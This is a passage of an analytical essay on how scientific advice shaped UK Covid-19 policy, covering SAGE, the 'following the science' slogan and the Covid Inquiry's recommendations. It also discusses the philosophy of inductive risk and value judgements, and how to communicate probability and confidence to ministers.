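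The televised press conferences made the imbalance worse. Cairney describes advisers "flanking" ministers to lend them credibility, and viewers who saw Vallance beside the prime minister could easily assume that he had helped to make the decision. But Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had no policy or operational role, and that he might spend 45 minutes in Downing Street in the morning and not return until the next day. He agreed that he was sometimes asked to leave while further meetings went on.

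If ministers present a closure as what the science requires, people who oppose it have to attack the science. A restaurant owner might accept every figure in SAGE's papers and still think the closure did too much harm. That is a legitimate political objection, but a minister who claims only to be following the science doesn't have to answer it. People then argue about whether the models are right, and soon about whether the modellers are competent or honest.

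As civil servants, Vallance and Whitty were badly placed to correct the impression. Cairney draws on research into interest groups, which finds that insiders keep their access to government by keeping disagreements in-house and not criticising its decisions in public. The academics on SAGE had more freedom, provided they made clear that they were giving personal views. If Vallance had said at a press briefing that the prime minister had really decided on economic grounds, he would have been commenting on the prime minister's politics, but if he said nothing, the public would go on thinking that the scientists had decided.

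In The New World's *The lessons we need to learn from the Covid inquiry*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that senior advisers should have an explicit commitment to the public good, so that they can point out when policy departs from their recommendations. This seems workable, because "SAGE did not advise this" is a statement of fact. Ball also criticised Whitty and Vallance for refusing to condemn Cummings's trip to County Durham during the first lockdown. But publicly judging the conduct of the prime minister's chief adviser is much closer to politics, even if that conduct made people less willing to obey the rules.

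Ministers could have explained the trade-off themselves. Sunak told Nelson in 2022 that the briefing notes for ministers' interviews had kept them from discussing the side effects of lockdown, and that "I wasn't allowed to talk about the trade-off". He was then campaigning to lead his party, and many of its members had come to dislike lockdowns, so he had a reason to distance himself from the policy. As chancellor, he had also been the minister best placed to insist on publishing the economic case.

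Something similar happened in private. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty recalled that requests "flooded" his office, which had fewer than 20 people even at its peak. Many were about policy, and he tried to turn those away by asking why a doctor or scientist needed to answer them. Vallance wrote in his diary in early May 2020 that ministers "try to make the science give the answers", according to Civil Service World's *'No.10 chaos as usual'*. He also described SAGE and its two chairs in the diary as "human shields". Vallance wrote these notes late in the evening to clear his head and sometimes disagreed with them two days later, so a single entry is weak evidence, but Whitty's testimony under oath describes much the same behaviour.

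### Did ministers follow the science?

In the first months of the pandemic, UK ministers mostly followed their scientific advice. Cairney compared SAGE's minutes and meeting papers from January to June 2020 with government policy up to and during the first lockdown, and also drew on the evidence that advisers gave to House of Commons committees. He went through the March meetings one by one and found that ministers kept up with the advice. Even choices that critics later attacked, such as not limiting international travel and not requiring face masks, were consistent with what SAGE advised at the time.

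Ministers and their advisers agreed on more than facts. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, where people lack knowledge, from ambiguity, where they can understand a problem in more than one way. The speed at which the virus was spreading was uncertain, while the question of whether Britain should try to eliminate it or only manage it was ambiguous and depended partly on values. Ministers took advice from SAGE on both, and they and their advisers described the epidemic as something to manage over the long term.

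However, a close match between advice and policy does not show who was following whom, because scientists had to some extent already fitted their advice to a guess about what ministers would accept. Other advisers shared Edmunds's doubt that a lockdown was politically acceptable. The Inquiry, as quoted in The New World, blamed the "conservatism" of SAGE's early advice partly on participants who did not believe lockdowns would be "a palatable policy response". Cairney likewise found that advisers worked within what seemed feasible in British politics.

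Ministers described the result of one important choice as following expert advice, although SAGE had labelled the choice political. In late February the modellers set out two strategies. The government could begin with strict measures and gradually relax them, or begin with a few and add more. In their paper, the modellers called this a "political decision". Yet Freedman (2020) writes in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19* that SAGE "ended up pushing the second option". There was a scientific argument for it, since adding measures one at a time would show what each achieved, but SAGE relied more on guesses about how long the public would comply. The government's plan of 3 March also implied a gradual approach, and Evans notes that the detailed reasoning behind it is not available.

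Evans argues that the slogan also slowed the government down. He measured how long ministers took to act on knowledge after SAGE recorded it in its minutes. To explain the delay, he borrows the idea of "externality", roughly how far a claim goes beyond the data behind it. "Britain has 13 confirmed cases" has little externality and is easy to support, while "The epidemic will peak in three months, and closing schools will lower the peak" has a great deal and takes much longer to establish. A government that promises to follow the science will tend to wait for claims like the second one.

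SAGE's modellers warned on 3 February that accurate estimates would probably take weeks after widespread outbreaks began. On 25 February SAGE agreed that further work was unlikely to change its conclusions in the short term. On 13 March it still saw no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay household isolation, but for the first time it treated the lack of a clear answer as a reason to go ahead. Evans asks whether SAGE could have reasoned this way ten days earlier, when it already thought sustained transmission highly likely.

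Evans's evidence is limited because the minutes do not record what Vallance and Whitty told ministers in person, and he chose not to interview SAGE's members because he was writing during the deadly second wave. It is hard to know whether a government with a different slogan would have moved faster. Still, his conclusion fits with Cairney's, though their emphasis differs. Ministers could follow SAGE's advice closely and still be at fault for not asking for advice they could have acted on sooner.

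Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, reached a similar view through his work on the official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The inquiry found that ministers had accepted convenient intelligence without examining it. In July 2002 they asked the Joint Intelligence Committee how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons in a war, assuming that it had them. Freedman thinks that because nobody challenges welcome advice, it can be as dangerous as the more common worry, leaders who reject unwelcome advice. In early March 2020, advice to wait suited ministers who wanted to put off the economic damage of a lockdown.

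He wants ministers to question advisers early and persistently. This might have helped protect care homes. Ferguson said that SAGE had "always worked under the assumption" that care homes would be shielded from infection, since this was government policy. A minister who asked about SAGE's assumptions could have learned this and sent someone to check whether the homes were being shielded. Ministers should also have been better than modellers at judging what the public would tolerate. SAGE's behavioural scientists warned on 13 March that parts of the public would lose trust if Britain did not adopt measures seen elsewhere and failed to explain why.

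This is a better model than following the science, but it is demanding for politicians and their officials. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a 2019 review had found that only 10% of entrants to the civil service's graduate scheme for future leaders had degrees in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. As a result, he said, there "isn't always a good receiving system for science". The government later set a target of 50%.

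### Dominic Cummings at SAGE

Closer contact between politicians and scientists makes it easier for politicians to influence the advice they receive. This danger became a public controversy in April 2020, when newspapers reported that Cummings had attended SAGE meetings. Critics feared that the prime minister's chief adviser was steering the group towards the advice Johnson wanted. The government had not published the minutes or the list of participants, so nobody outside could tell whether this was true.

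According to Freedman, the first batch of minutes, which ran to early May, showed that Cummings had sat in on four meetings and played a minor role, though minutes would not necessarily show whether someone softened a remark because a powerful political aide was listening. But Freedman doubts that manipulation explains what went wrong. He compares the affair to the claim that Tony Blair's press chief had "sexed up" the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons. People kept believing that claim after three public inquiries found it unfounded, perhaps because deliberate distortion is a more compelling explanation than expert error.

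A political adviser can properly listen to scientists and ask what they mean, but it would have been improper for Cummings to help decide what SAGE concluded. The government could have made this distinction clear from the start by publishing who attended and in what capacity.

### Published minutes and a rival SAGE

SAGE decided on 16 March to put many of its papers online, but the minutes did not follow until 29 May. One official argument for keeping members' names secret was that people might lobby them. This made little sense for scientists who were already giving interviews about their work. Publication allowed outsiders to test the government's "following the science" slogan for the first time. Evans and Cairney both relied on the minutes, and in October the public learned from them that ministers had not adopted a circuit breaker.

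But only the scientific advice was published, so people could now read what SAGE thought about closing schools while the Treasury's view stayed private. The minutes made it easier to see when ministers departed from scientific advice, but they didn't show whether ministers had a good reason.

On 4 May 2020 scientists led by Sir David King, who had been Government Chief Scientific Adviser during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE. It offered its own advice in public and claimed some credit for the release of SAGE's membership and papers. It argued for eliminating the virus, while SAGE had helped the government plan to manage it. Some people belonged to both groups. Cairney judged that Independent SAGE mainly influenced people who already agreed with it, though it also contributed to work on race and ethnicity that the government was following.

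Independent SAGE gave the public an open discussion while the official SAGE was still secretive, but its name and format also fit the idea that science could settle policy. Whether a country can eliminate a virus is largely a technical question, but accepting the border controls and restrictions this would take is a political choice. Because two groups called SAGE were on opposite sides, people could easily mistake a disagreement about aims for a dispute over whose scientists were better.

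### Trust, compliance and abuse

A defender of the slogan could plausibly argue that the government needed millions of people to change how they lived within days, and that the public was more likely to listen to a doctor than to a politician. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance with the first lockdown, and the campaign ran while Whitty and Vallance appeared regularly on television.

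But it is hard to give the two men much of the credit on this evidence. Communications experts in Downing Street had developed the message without input from the health service or behavioural scientists, and Hallett attributes its success to its simplicity. People were also frightened of the virus, and the police could enforce the rules. In any case, the possible effect on compliance is a good argument for the press conferences but a much weaker one for the slogan, because advisers can explain the evidence on television without a minister claiming to follow it. Johnson could have let Whitty describe the likely number of hospital admissions and then explained why he had chosen to close restaurants but not every workplace.

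Hallett concluded that some experts suffered "appalling abuse and threats" because of the false impression that SAGE was behind every decision. Stuart Wainwright, who directed the Government Office for Science from 2019 to 2023, told the Inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice and minutes had also led to more abuse, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Some members needed counselling and security advice.

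Both explanations are probably right. Publication made it easier to find out who the scientists were, and the slogan gave angry people a reason to blame them. Nobody has shown how much each contributed, but they suggest different remedies. If publication were the main cause, more secrecy might protect advisers. Misplaced responsibility also appears to have mattered. A 2022 commentary in The Conversation noted that scientists were "under fire" even though ministers had often not followed their advice. It cited Margaret Thatcher's saying that "advisers advise, ministers decide".

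### What the Inquiry recommended

Several of Hallett's 19 recommendations concern expert advice. The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that it "broadly agrees" with them. The table compares the main proposals with what the government promised.

| The Inquiry's recommendation | The UK government's reply |
|---|---|
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice, and expert groups' minutes, at the earliest opportunity unless there is good reason not to | Will try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. Makes no specific promise about economic or social advice |
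| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | Already keeps a register and will improve selection during 2026. Open calls are a "longer-term ambition" |
| Give advisers standard terms, including pay where needed, support services and security advice | Already offers support and security advice. Will review terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers |
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the outset | Has changed its guidance so that their chief scientific advisers can observe from the start |
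| Use a central taskforce to commission advice and combine it | Has drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce in the Cabinet Office |

The taskforce could bring economic and scientific evidence together before ministers decide, giving them the combined assessment that the government lacked in 2020. Better support for advisers is also overdue. But the recommendation on publication is the most relevant to the slogan, and the reply to it is disappointing. If a future government publishes SAGE's advice but keeps the economic advice private, the public will again see only part of the basis for a decision.

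The UK government also wants to keep wide discretion over sharing advice. It says that sharing could sometimes have harmful effects, and that the government of the day should assess the risks against factors including "public opinion". Withholding details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but withholding advice because of how the public might react is much closer to what ministers did over BSE. The Inquiry did not list public opinion among its examples of good reasons for secrecy. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response accepts the same recommendation without this qualification and names a senior official accountable for carrying it out. The UK government's reply names nobody and sets no deadline for publishing economic advice.

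## Can advisers leave value judgements to ministers?

The Covid Inquiry wants governments to publish scientific advice alongside the economic and social advice that ministers weigh against it. This works best if scientists can keep their own values out of the scientific advice. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether they can, and much of the argument is about how much evidence is enough.

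### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements by doing their job, part of which, he thought, is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, quotes Rudner's view that this decision is a "function of the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Rudner contrasted a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. We would want much better evidence before declaring the drug safe than before approving the buckles.

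The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. With a fixed amount of evidence, scientists can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose advisers have to tell ministers whether a new virus is spreading in Britain. If they wait until laboratories have confirmed many cases, they will rarely raise a false alarm, but a real epidemic will have more time to spread. If they warn ministers after a few suspicious cases, they will miss fewer epidemics but cause more needless disruption. How long they should wait depends partly on which mistake is worse, and they can't determine that from virology.

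Rudner placed the risk at the point where a scientist reaches a conclusion, but Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that it also arises much earlier. Her example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats for two years, compare their tumours with those of undosed rats, and treat a difference as real only if it passes a test of statistical significance. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, so it tends to leave the public with too little protection, while a more lenient one tends to burden industry with unnecessary rules. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a study of 200 already cost about $3 million.

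Pathologists also had to decide which growths were cancerous. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists evaluated slides of female rats' livers for that study, and the same slides were evaluated again in 1980 and 1990, with different results. The paper industry requested the 1990 evaluation, in which seven pathologists disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote. The state of Maine then relaxed its regulation.

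Pathologists may leave people exposed to a carcinogen if they call every doubtful growth harmless, or impose pointless costs if they call every one cancerous. Hiding each rat's dose from them would normally help, but other liver damage made it clear which rats were on the higher doses, and those rats had most of the doubtful growths.

Even the final count was open to interpretation. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. This might mean that small doses are safe, or that 50 rats are too few to reveal one extra cancer in every hundred animals, an increase that would matter a great deal to a regulator responsible for millions of people.

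Douglas does not allow values to replace evidence. A toxicologist may demand stronger proof because a mistake would have serious consequences, but must not conclude that dioxins are harmless because that would be convenient. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, a scientist who fears one kind of error could choose a statistical model that is unlikely to produce it. An outsider might be unable to tell whether the scientist was being cautious or had chosen the model to reach a conclusion decided in advance.

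### Reporting a probability and leaving the rest to others

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to make a value judgement, but denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses. They can work out how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis can matter to many people in different ways, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. A forecast that a river has a 20% chance of flooding is useful both to a hospital, which may move its patients, and to a golf club, which may do nothing.

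Some simple arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose that a threat has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking when the second total is smaller, which happens when

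*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an outbreak would kill 2,000 people, most of them elderly, and a precaution that costs £200 million would halve the deaths. Experts put the probability of the outbreak at 20%. One minister values each life at £2 million, which makes the loss £4 billion. Another counts the years of life lost, an average of eight per person, and values each year at £62,500, which makes the loss £1 billion.

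| How the minister values the loss | Loss (*L*) | Action threshold | Expected benefit at 20% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million per life | £4 billion | 10% | £400 million | Take the precaution |
| £62,500 per year of life | £1 billion | 40% | £100 million | Do not take it |

Both ministers believe everything the experts have told them, but they reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how to value the lives of elderly people. If the experts had reported only that the outbreak was "not likely enough to justify action", they would have settled that disagreement, perhaps without noticing, in favour of the minister who counts years of life. By reporting the probability of 20%, they leave the value judgement to a minister, whom voters can remove.

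The same arithmetic helps show when advisers need a more exact answer. If they can say only that the probability lies between 15% and 30%, neither minister's decision changes, and waiting for better data would waste time. A range of 5% to 30% would leave the minister who counts lives unsure what to do, but would not affect the other minister's decision. The effectiveness of the precaution matters as much as the probability. If it would prevent only a quarter of the deaths, the thresholds double to 20% and 80%. The estimate then equals the threshold of the minister who counts lives, who had been confident about acting.

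But the formula treats every loss as money that a later gain could replace, whereas nobody can reverse a death. If the minister who counts years of life gave double weight to irreversible harm, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%. Precautions can also do lasting damage, for example to a child who never catches up on missed schooling. The formula ignores rights, and it ignores who is harmed, so a closure that slightly inconveniences millions of people can count the same as one that ruins a few thousand. It also compares acting now with never acting, although ministers can often wait for more information. The harm from waiting grows quickly when infections are doubling every few days.

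Sometimes experts have no defensible probability to put into the formula. In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's general approach without relying on exact numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argued that scientists can largely avoid value judgements by expressing their uncertainty carefully, on a scale from purely qualitative evidence to precise probabilities. They can weaken a claim until the evidence clearly supports it. If they cannot justify "20%", they might be able to justify "between 5% and 50%", or only "we cannot rule it out". Betz's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and has rules for describing uncertainty.

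Isaac Levi offered another defence in 1960. He argued that scientists accept their profession's standards of proof when they join it, so a researcher who follows the usual 5% rule for statistical significance makes no personal value judgement. But the profession still made one when it set the rule, and in a new kind of emergency there may be no agreed standard to follow.

### What a probability leaves out

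Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists could report probabilities instead. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be mistaken. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws but tried to repair it, partly by examining the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. An expert's opinion may be vague or divided, while the minister's briefing has room for only one word or number. If that opinion falls between two categories, someone has to choose whether to err towards alarm or reassurance. Stephen John's reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (2015), makes a similar point about the IPCC, which also has to "translate" its claims.

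This is true but often unimportant. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch 2021), a philosopher's analysis of SAGE's minutes and papers, calls a value judgement "momentous" to the extent that decisions depend on it. Rounding 18% up to 20% would not change either minister's decision in the example. The choices advisers make before they arrive at a number can matter far more.

One of these is the choice of model. In early March 2020, SAGE assumed that the country would use restrictions once, for 13 to 17 weeks. On that assumption, completely suppressing the virus in the spring would only lead to a disastrous wave in the autumn, so a milder approach looked better. In its paper of 16 March, Imperial College considered closing schools repeatedly, for about two-thirds of the time over at least 18 months, and suppression then looked like the best option. Birch thinks this explains the change in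 SAGE's advice better than the new data on intensive care does, because SAGE had expected since late February that hospitals could run out of beds. The modellers had started to treat as possible a policy that had previously seemed too extreme to consider, and that was partly a judgement about what a society should be willing to bear.

Advisers also choose which outcomes to measure. SAGE's modellers estimated infections, hospital admissions and deaths, but not lost schooling. A minister who sees a column for deaths and none for education may well give education less weight, however accurate the figures are. *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making* (Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues, 2022) compared Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, and found that scientific advice reflected social and economic values as well as the advisers' mainly medical backgrounds. The study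 relied on official documents and media reports, so it could not measure how much those values changed the advice.

The choice of question can remove an option before anyone estimates its effects, as happened with lockdowns in early 2020 (discussed in John's *Speaking (Some) Truths to Power*). In a less familiar example, SAGE's minutes of 11 February record that "it is not possible" to expand laboratory capacity enough to test for the new virus alongside flu by the following winter. Birch (2020), in a draft of *Science and policy in extremis*, observed that this seemingly factual claim about laboratories depends on the political assumption that the government would not make testing a national priority. The government later did make it a priority and built the capacity.

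Jeffrey's and Betz's advice would not have exposed that assumption. Even if a careful adviser had replaced "not possible" with "very unlikely", ministers would not have learned that the answer depended on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise criticises Betz's proposal for not dealing with the earlier stages of research, but allows that separating evidence from values at the final stage may be worthwhile in itself. This seems right, because reporting a probability leaves the last and most visible choice to the minister. Advisers still have to disclose their own earlier choices in some other way.

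Most philosophers of science now doubt that policy-relevant research can be free of values. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift over recent decades towards giving values more influence in every phase of research. The value-free ideal still has defenders, though, and Sikorski (2024) lists Betz among several who have recently viewed it more favourably.

### Should advisers recommend a policy?

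An adviser who has disclosed every assumption still has to decide whether to tell ministers what to do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles an expert can play. The table applies them to school closures.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Reports research without reference to a decision | Publishes a study of how children spread the virus |
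| Science arbiter | Answers decision-makers' factual questions | Estimates how far a six-week closure would reduce hospital admissions |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | Urges ministers to close schools |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Sets out a range of options, and often widens it | Compares full closure, part-time attendance, smaller classes and staying open |

Pielke thinks all four roles have a place in a democracy. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive and only needs to know where it is heading, so a science arbiter is enough. When people disagree about values or the facts are very uncertain, an expert has to choose between advocating an option and setting out the alternatives. Pielke worries most about what he calls stealth advocacy, when an expert claims only to be reporting the science while pressing for a policy.

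An honest broker cannot be entirely neutral, because someone has to decide which options to include. But widening the list of options is a good remedy for omissions like SAGE's over testing and lockdowns. This usually takes a committee, since one expert rarely knows enough about every alternative.

Birch uses a simpler distinction, between *normatively light* and *normatively heavy* advice. Light advice describes what would probably follow from each action, or identifies which action would best achieve a given aim, without recommending a policy option. Heavy advice recommends an option, and so implicitly advises against the others. Light advice still contains some value judgements, but it leaves ministers to choose between the options.

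In March 2020 the modeller Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that "SAGE does not recommend policy". Birch found that this was mostly true until the end of February and much less so afterwards. On 26 February a SAGE paper noted that a limited set of measures "might be the preferred outcome for the NHS". By 9 March the wording had become "implementing a subset of measures would be ideal". A week later, Ferguson's team at Imperial called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time", and the modelling sub-group advised the government to follow it as soon as practical. On 18 March SAGE itself advised closing schools across the country.

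SAGE often wrote that "the science supports" a measure. Birch places this phrase on the border between light and heavy advice. It seems worse than either, because it has the effect of a recommendation but ministers aren't told that anyone has weighed one harm against another. This is very close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, even if SAGE's members were only trying to be cautious.

Birch thinks that advisers should normally keep their advice light, because the choice between policies is usually a *mixed judgement*, one that depends on both scientific facts and values. SAGE called the choice between strict and mild initial measures a "political decision", but it also depended on which approach would slow the epidemic better, and ministers could not work that out for themselves. If the advisers make the whole judgement, however, nobody properly answers for the values in it, which Birch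 calls an *accountability gap*. Voters cannot remove a member of SAGE, and a minister can answer any criticism by saying that the experts recommended the policy.

### The exception for grave emergencies

Birch makes an exception when many lives are in immediate danger and no adequate plan exists. He borrows from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break ordinary moral rules when their whole community is in peril. In Birch's version, advisers may tell ministers what to do if three conditions hold. The advisers must have good reason to believe that a particular action is the best available way to prevent a terrible outcome. A neutral list of options must be unlikely to lead ministers to take that action. And the outcome must be so catastrophic for society that preventing it matters more than the advisers' usual obligations, including that of leaving room for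 democratic accountability.

Birch argues that the advisers who called for suppression on 16 March 2020 met these conditions. Hundreds of thousands of lives were at risk, ministers could easily have misunderstood a complicated set of alternatives, and any government would be reluctant to reverse its strategy in public. Some critics reply that Imperial's model was too tentative to justify such a recommendation. Birch answers that the case also rested on several other models and the news from Wuhan and Lombardy, which suggested that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

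But the exception might also have covered SAGE's advice on 5 March, when it favoured milder measures because it believed full suppression would lead to something worse in the autumn. Birch accepts that SAGE plausibly met the other two conditions that day, and says it fell outside the exception only because its belief was not justified. This is a serious difficulty, because advisers who are wrong usually think they have good reasons, and so cannot use the rule to tell whether their situation is like that of 5 March or 16 March.

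The Omicron wave, which came after Birch's article, is another hard case. SAGE's advisers could reasonably have believed that only tighter restrictions would prevent a disaster, but they kept their advice conditional on what ministers wanted to achieve. Johnson did not tighten the rules, and no disaster followed. That may have been luck, but a firm instruction to lock down would have made it harder for him to give weight to the uncertainty about Omicron's severity.

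Someone also has to decide when the emergency has begun. In his 2020 draft, Birch wrote that ideally the government should decide this, by explicitly asking its advisers for a single recommendation. Ministers would then at least be answerable for creating the accountability gap. He acknowledged that this probably did not happen in March 2020, when the modellers at Imperial in effect took the decision themselves, and SPI-M and then SAGE followed.

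If advisers can declare the emergency, they have too much discretion. The condition about ministers' likely response makes this worse, because advisers who think a minister cares too little about infections will expect a neutral list of options to fail. The rule therefore gives them the most freedom when they disagree with the minister about values. The exception also has no clear end. Birch applies it again to September 2020, when he thinks SAGE could have told ministers to adopt its whole shortlist at once, but by then ministers had had six months to prepare. If their failure to plan helps to permit heavy advice, advisers would gain the most power under the least prepared governments.

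Birch's best argument about September 2020 is that a clear recommendation would have forced ministers to follow it or be seen to reject it. A recommendation can therefore make ministers more accountable when they reject it, though it makes them less accountable when they accept it. The gain in accountability depends on prompt publication, and SAGE's advice that month stayed private for three weeks.

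Advisers can often get the clarity Birch wants without choosing the aim. On 16 March SAGE could have told ministers: "If you want to prevent hospitals from running out of intensive-care beds, you need to close schools this week, and we know of nothing milder that would work." A minister would be unlikely to misunderstand that advice. It would not persuade a minister who preferred to keep schools open and accept the consequences, but that minister would then have to defend the choice to the public. Ministers can also ask what the advisers would do, and the advisers can answer while making clear that their opinion depends partly on their own values.

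This leaves only a small role for uninvited heavy advice, perhaps when there is no time to explain the options or ministers have clearly failed to understand the danger. Birch's main safeguard is useful in any case. Advisers who recommend an action should describe the circumstances in which the government would seriously regret taking it. If they recommend closing schools, for example, they should say that children would suffer for nothing if most people were already immune, and explain why they think that very unlikely.

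### Is there really a boundary?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, doubts that advisers could keep to scientific questions even if they tried. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the expert committees that advise American regulators and concluded that they combined evidence with social and political judgement. They also negotiated with the agencies over which questions counted as science, so in her view people draw the boundary of science and could have drawn it elsewhere. She found that the arrangements that worked best politically left some room for this negotiation.

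Melanie Smallman, who spent seven years in British science advice and worked for two departmental chief scientific advisers, reached a similar view from experience. In a 2020 article for Research Professional News, she recalled that former colleagues had tried splitting each submission to ministers into a paper on the science, which the government could publish, and a confidential paper on policy. They gave up after several months because the direction of policy had shaped the questions and the choice of evidence, so they could not describe the science without revealing the policy advice.

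She also described a dispute over bovine tuberculosis, which badgers can pass to cattle. An independent scientific group reported in 2007 that testing cattle and controlling their movement would work better than killing badgers. David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, convened another panel, which recommended culling in the worst-affected areas. The independent group had a broad remit, while King's panel considered only the effect of culling, not whether it was practical or how it compared with alternatives such as vaccination. The two groups of competent scientists gave conflicting advice largely because they had answered different questions.

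The badger case is good evidence that the choice of question can determine the answer. The failed trial is weaker evidence against the boundary between scientific advice and political decisions. It shows that readers could have guessed the policy from the science, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep the policy secret, but not that the findings would have been different under another government. Publishing the request for advice together with the answer would resolve much of the difficulty.

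Evans, who also measured how slowly ministers acted on SAGE's advice, accepts that technical advice contains value judgements but thinks the distinction between technical and political work is still worth keeping. He and his colleague Harry Collins divide decision-making into a technical "phase" and a political one, according to what people are trying to do. People should try to act scientifically in the technical phase and democratically in the political one. Both phases can go on at the same time, and the same person can move between them. Evans points out that even strong critics of expert advice want science to inform democratic decisions, which would make little sense if science and politics were the same activity.

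Smallman's own conclusion supports Evans. She warns that pursuing scientific independence could lead people to disguise political issues as technical ones, leaving experts to make decisions that belong to elected politicians. Such a disguise is possible only if political and technical issues differ. Evans's distinction also explains what went wrong when modellers neglected lockdowns because they doubted that ministers would accept them. They let a guess about politics influence work that they should have done scientifically.

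Good intentions do not remove inductive risk. A pathologist who is trying only to be scientific still has to call a doubtful growth benign or cancerous. Jasanoff and Smallman are right that nobody can prepare advice without making such choices, and Evans is right that advisers and ministers should still have different jobs. Advisers therefore need to look for the choices that a minister might want to make differently.

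One way to find value judgements in scientific advice is to ask whether a minister who accepted all the evidence, but had different values, would want to change a statement. SAGE warned in September 2020 that infections might be doubling every seven days, and ministers of any party would want the same estimate. Its statement in February 2020 that Britain could not expand testing by the winter did contain a value judgement, because whether to pay for the expansion was a choice for ministers. SAGE could instead have told them how many laboratories, staff and supplies it would take.

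## How should uncertainty and disagreement be reported to a minister?

Advisers who leave value judgements to ministers must still say how sure they are, and ministers can easily misread them. In January 2021 NERVTAG, the committee on respiratory viruses, concluded that there was a "realistic possibility" that the fast-spreading Alpha variant was deadlier than earlier variants. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of 40% to just under 50%. A minister who didn't know this might have taken it to mean a 10% chance, or a tactful way of saying "very likely". Johnson told the public the next day that there was "some evidence" of higher mortality, which was fair but didn't indicate how likely it was. In February NERVTAG raised its estimate to "likely".

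### A fixed scale for words

A *probability yardstick* matches words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, so that writer and reader mean the same thing by them. The British yardstick comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for intelligence analysts across government. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) divides the yardstick into seven bands.

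| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scale's bands do not quite meet, so an analyst who puts a probability at 22% has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". This probably does little harm, because few intelligence judgements are precise enough for the difference to matter. The scale's main benefit may be that it makes analysts commit to a probability range. PHIA warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but would be true whether Y had a 2% or a 90% chance of happening.

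A scale that assigns probabilities to words helps only readers who know which scale the writer is using. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. In British intelligence, its upper limit is 75%. A minister who reads both an intelligence assessment and a climate report will therefore see "likely" used with two different meanings.

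### Why confidence needs its own rating

A minister cannot judge from a probability alone how good the evidence behind it is. An analyst might say that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election because careful polling shows a tied race, or because the analyst knows nothing about either candidate. British intelligence assessments therefore also carry an *analytic confidence* rating of high, moderate or low. Analysts choose the rating by considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state briefly where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it.

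Suppose advisers tell a minister that a new virus is unlikely to cause a serious outbreak, and put the probability at 30%. The only available precaution costs £200 million and would halve the £1 billion loss from an outbreak, so its action threshold is 40%. If the advisers have high confidence, because they have good data and expect no new evidence, the minister should not take the precaution and should turn to other problems.

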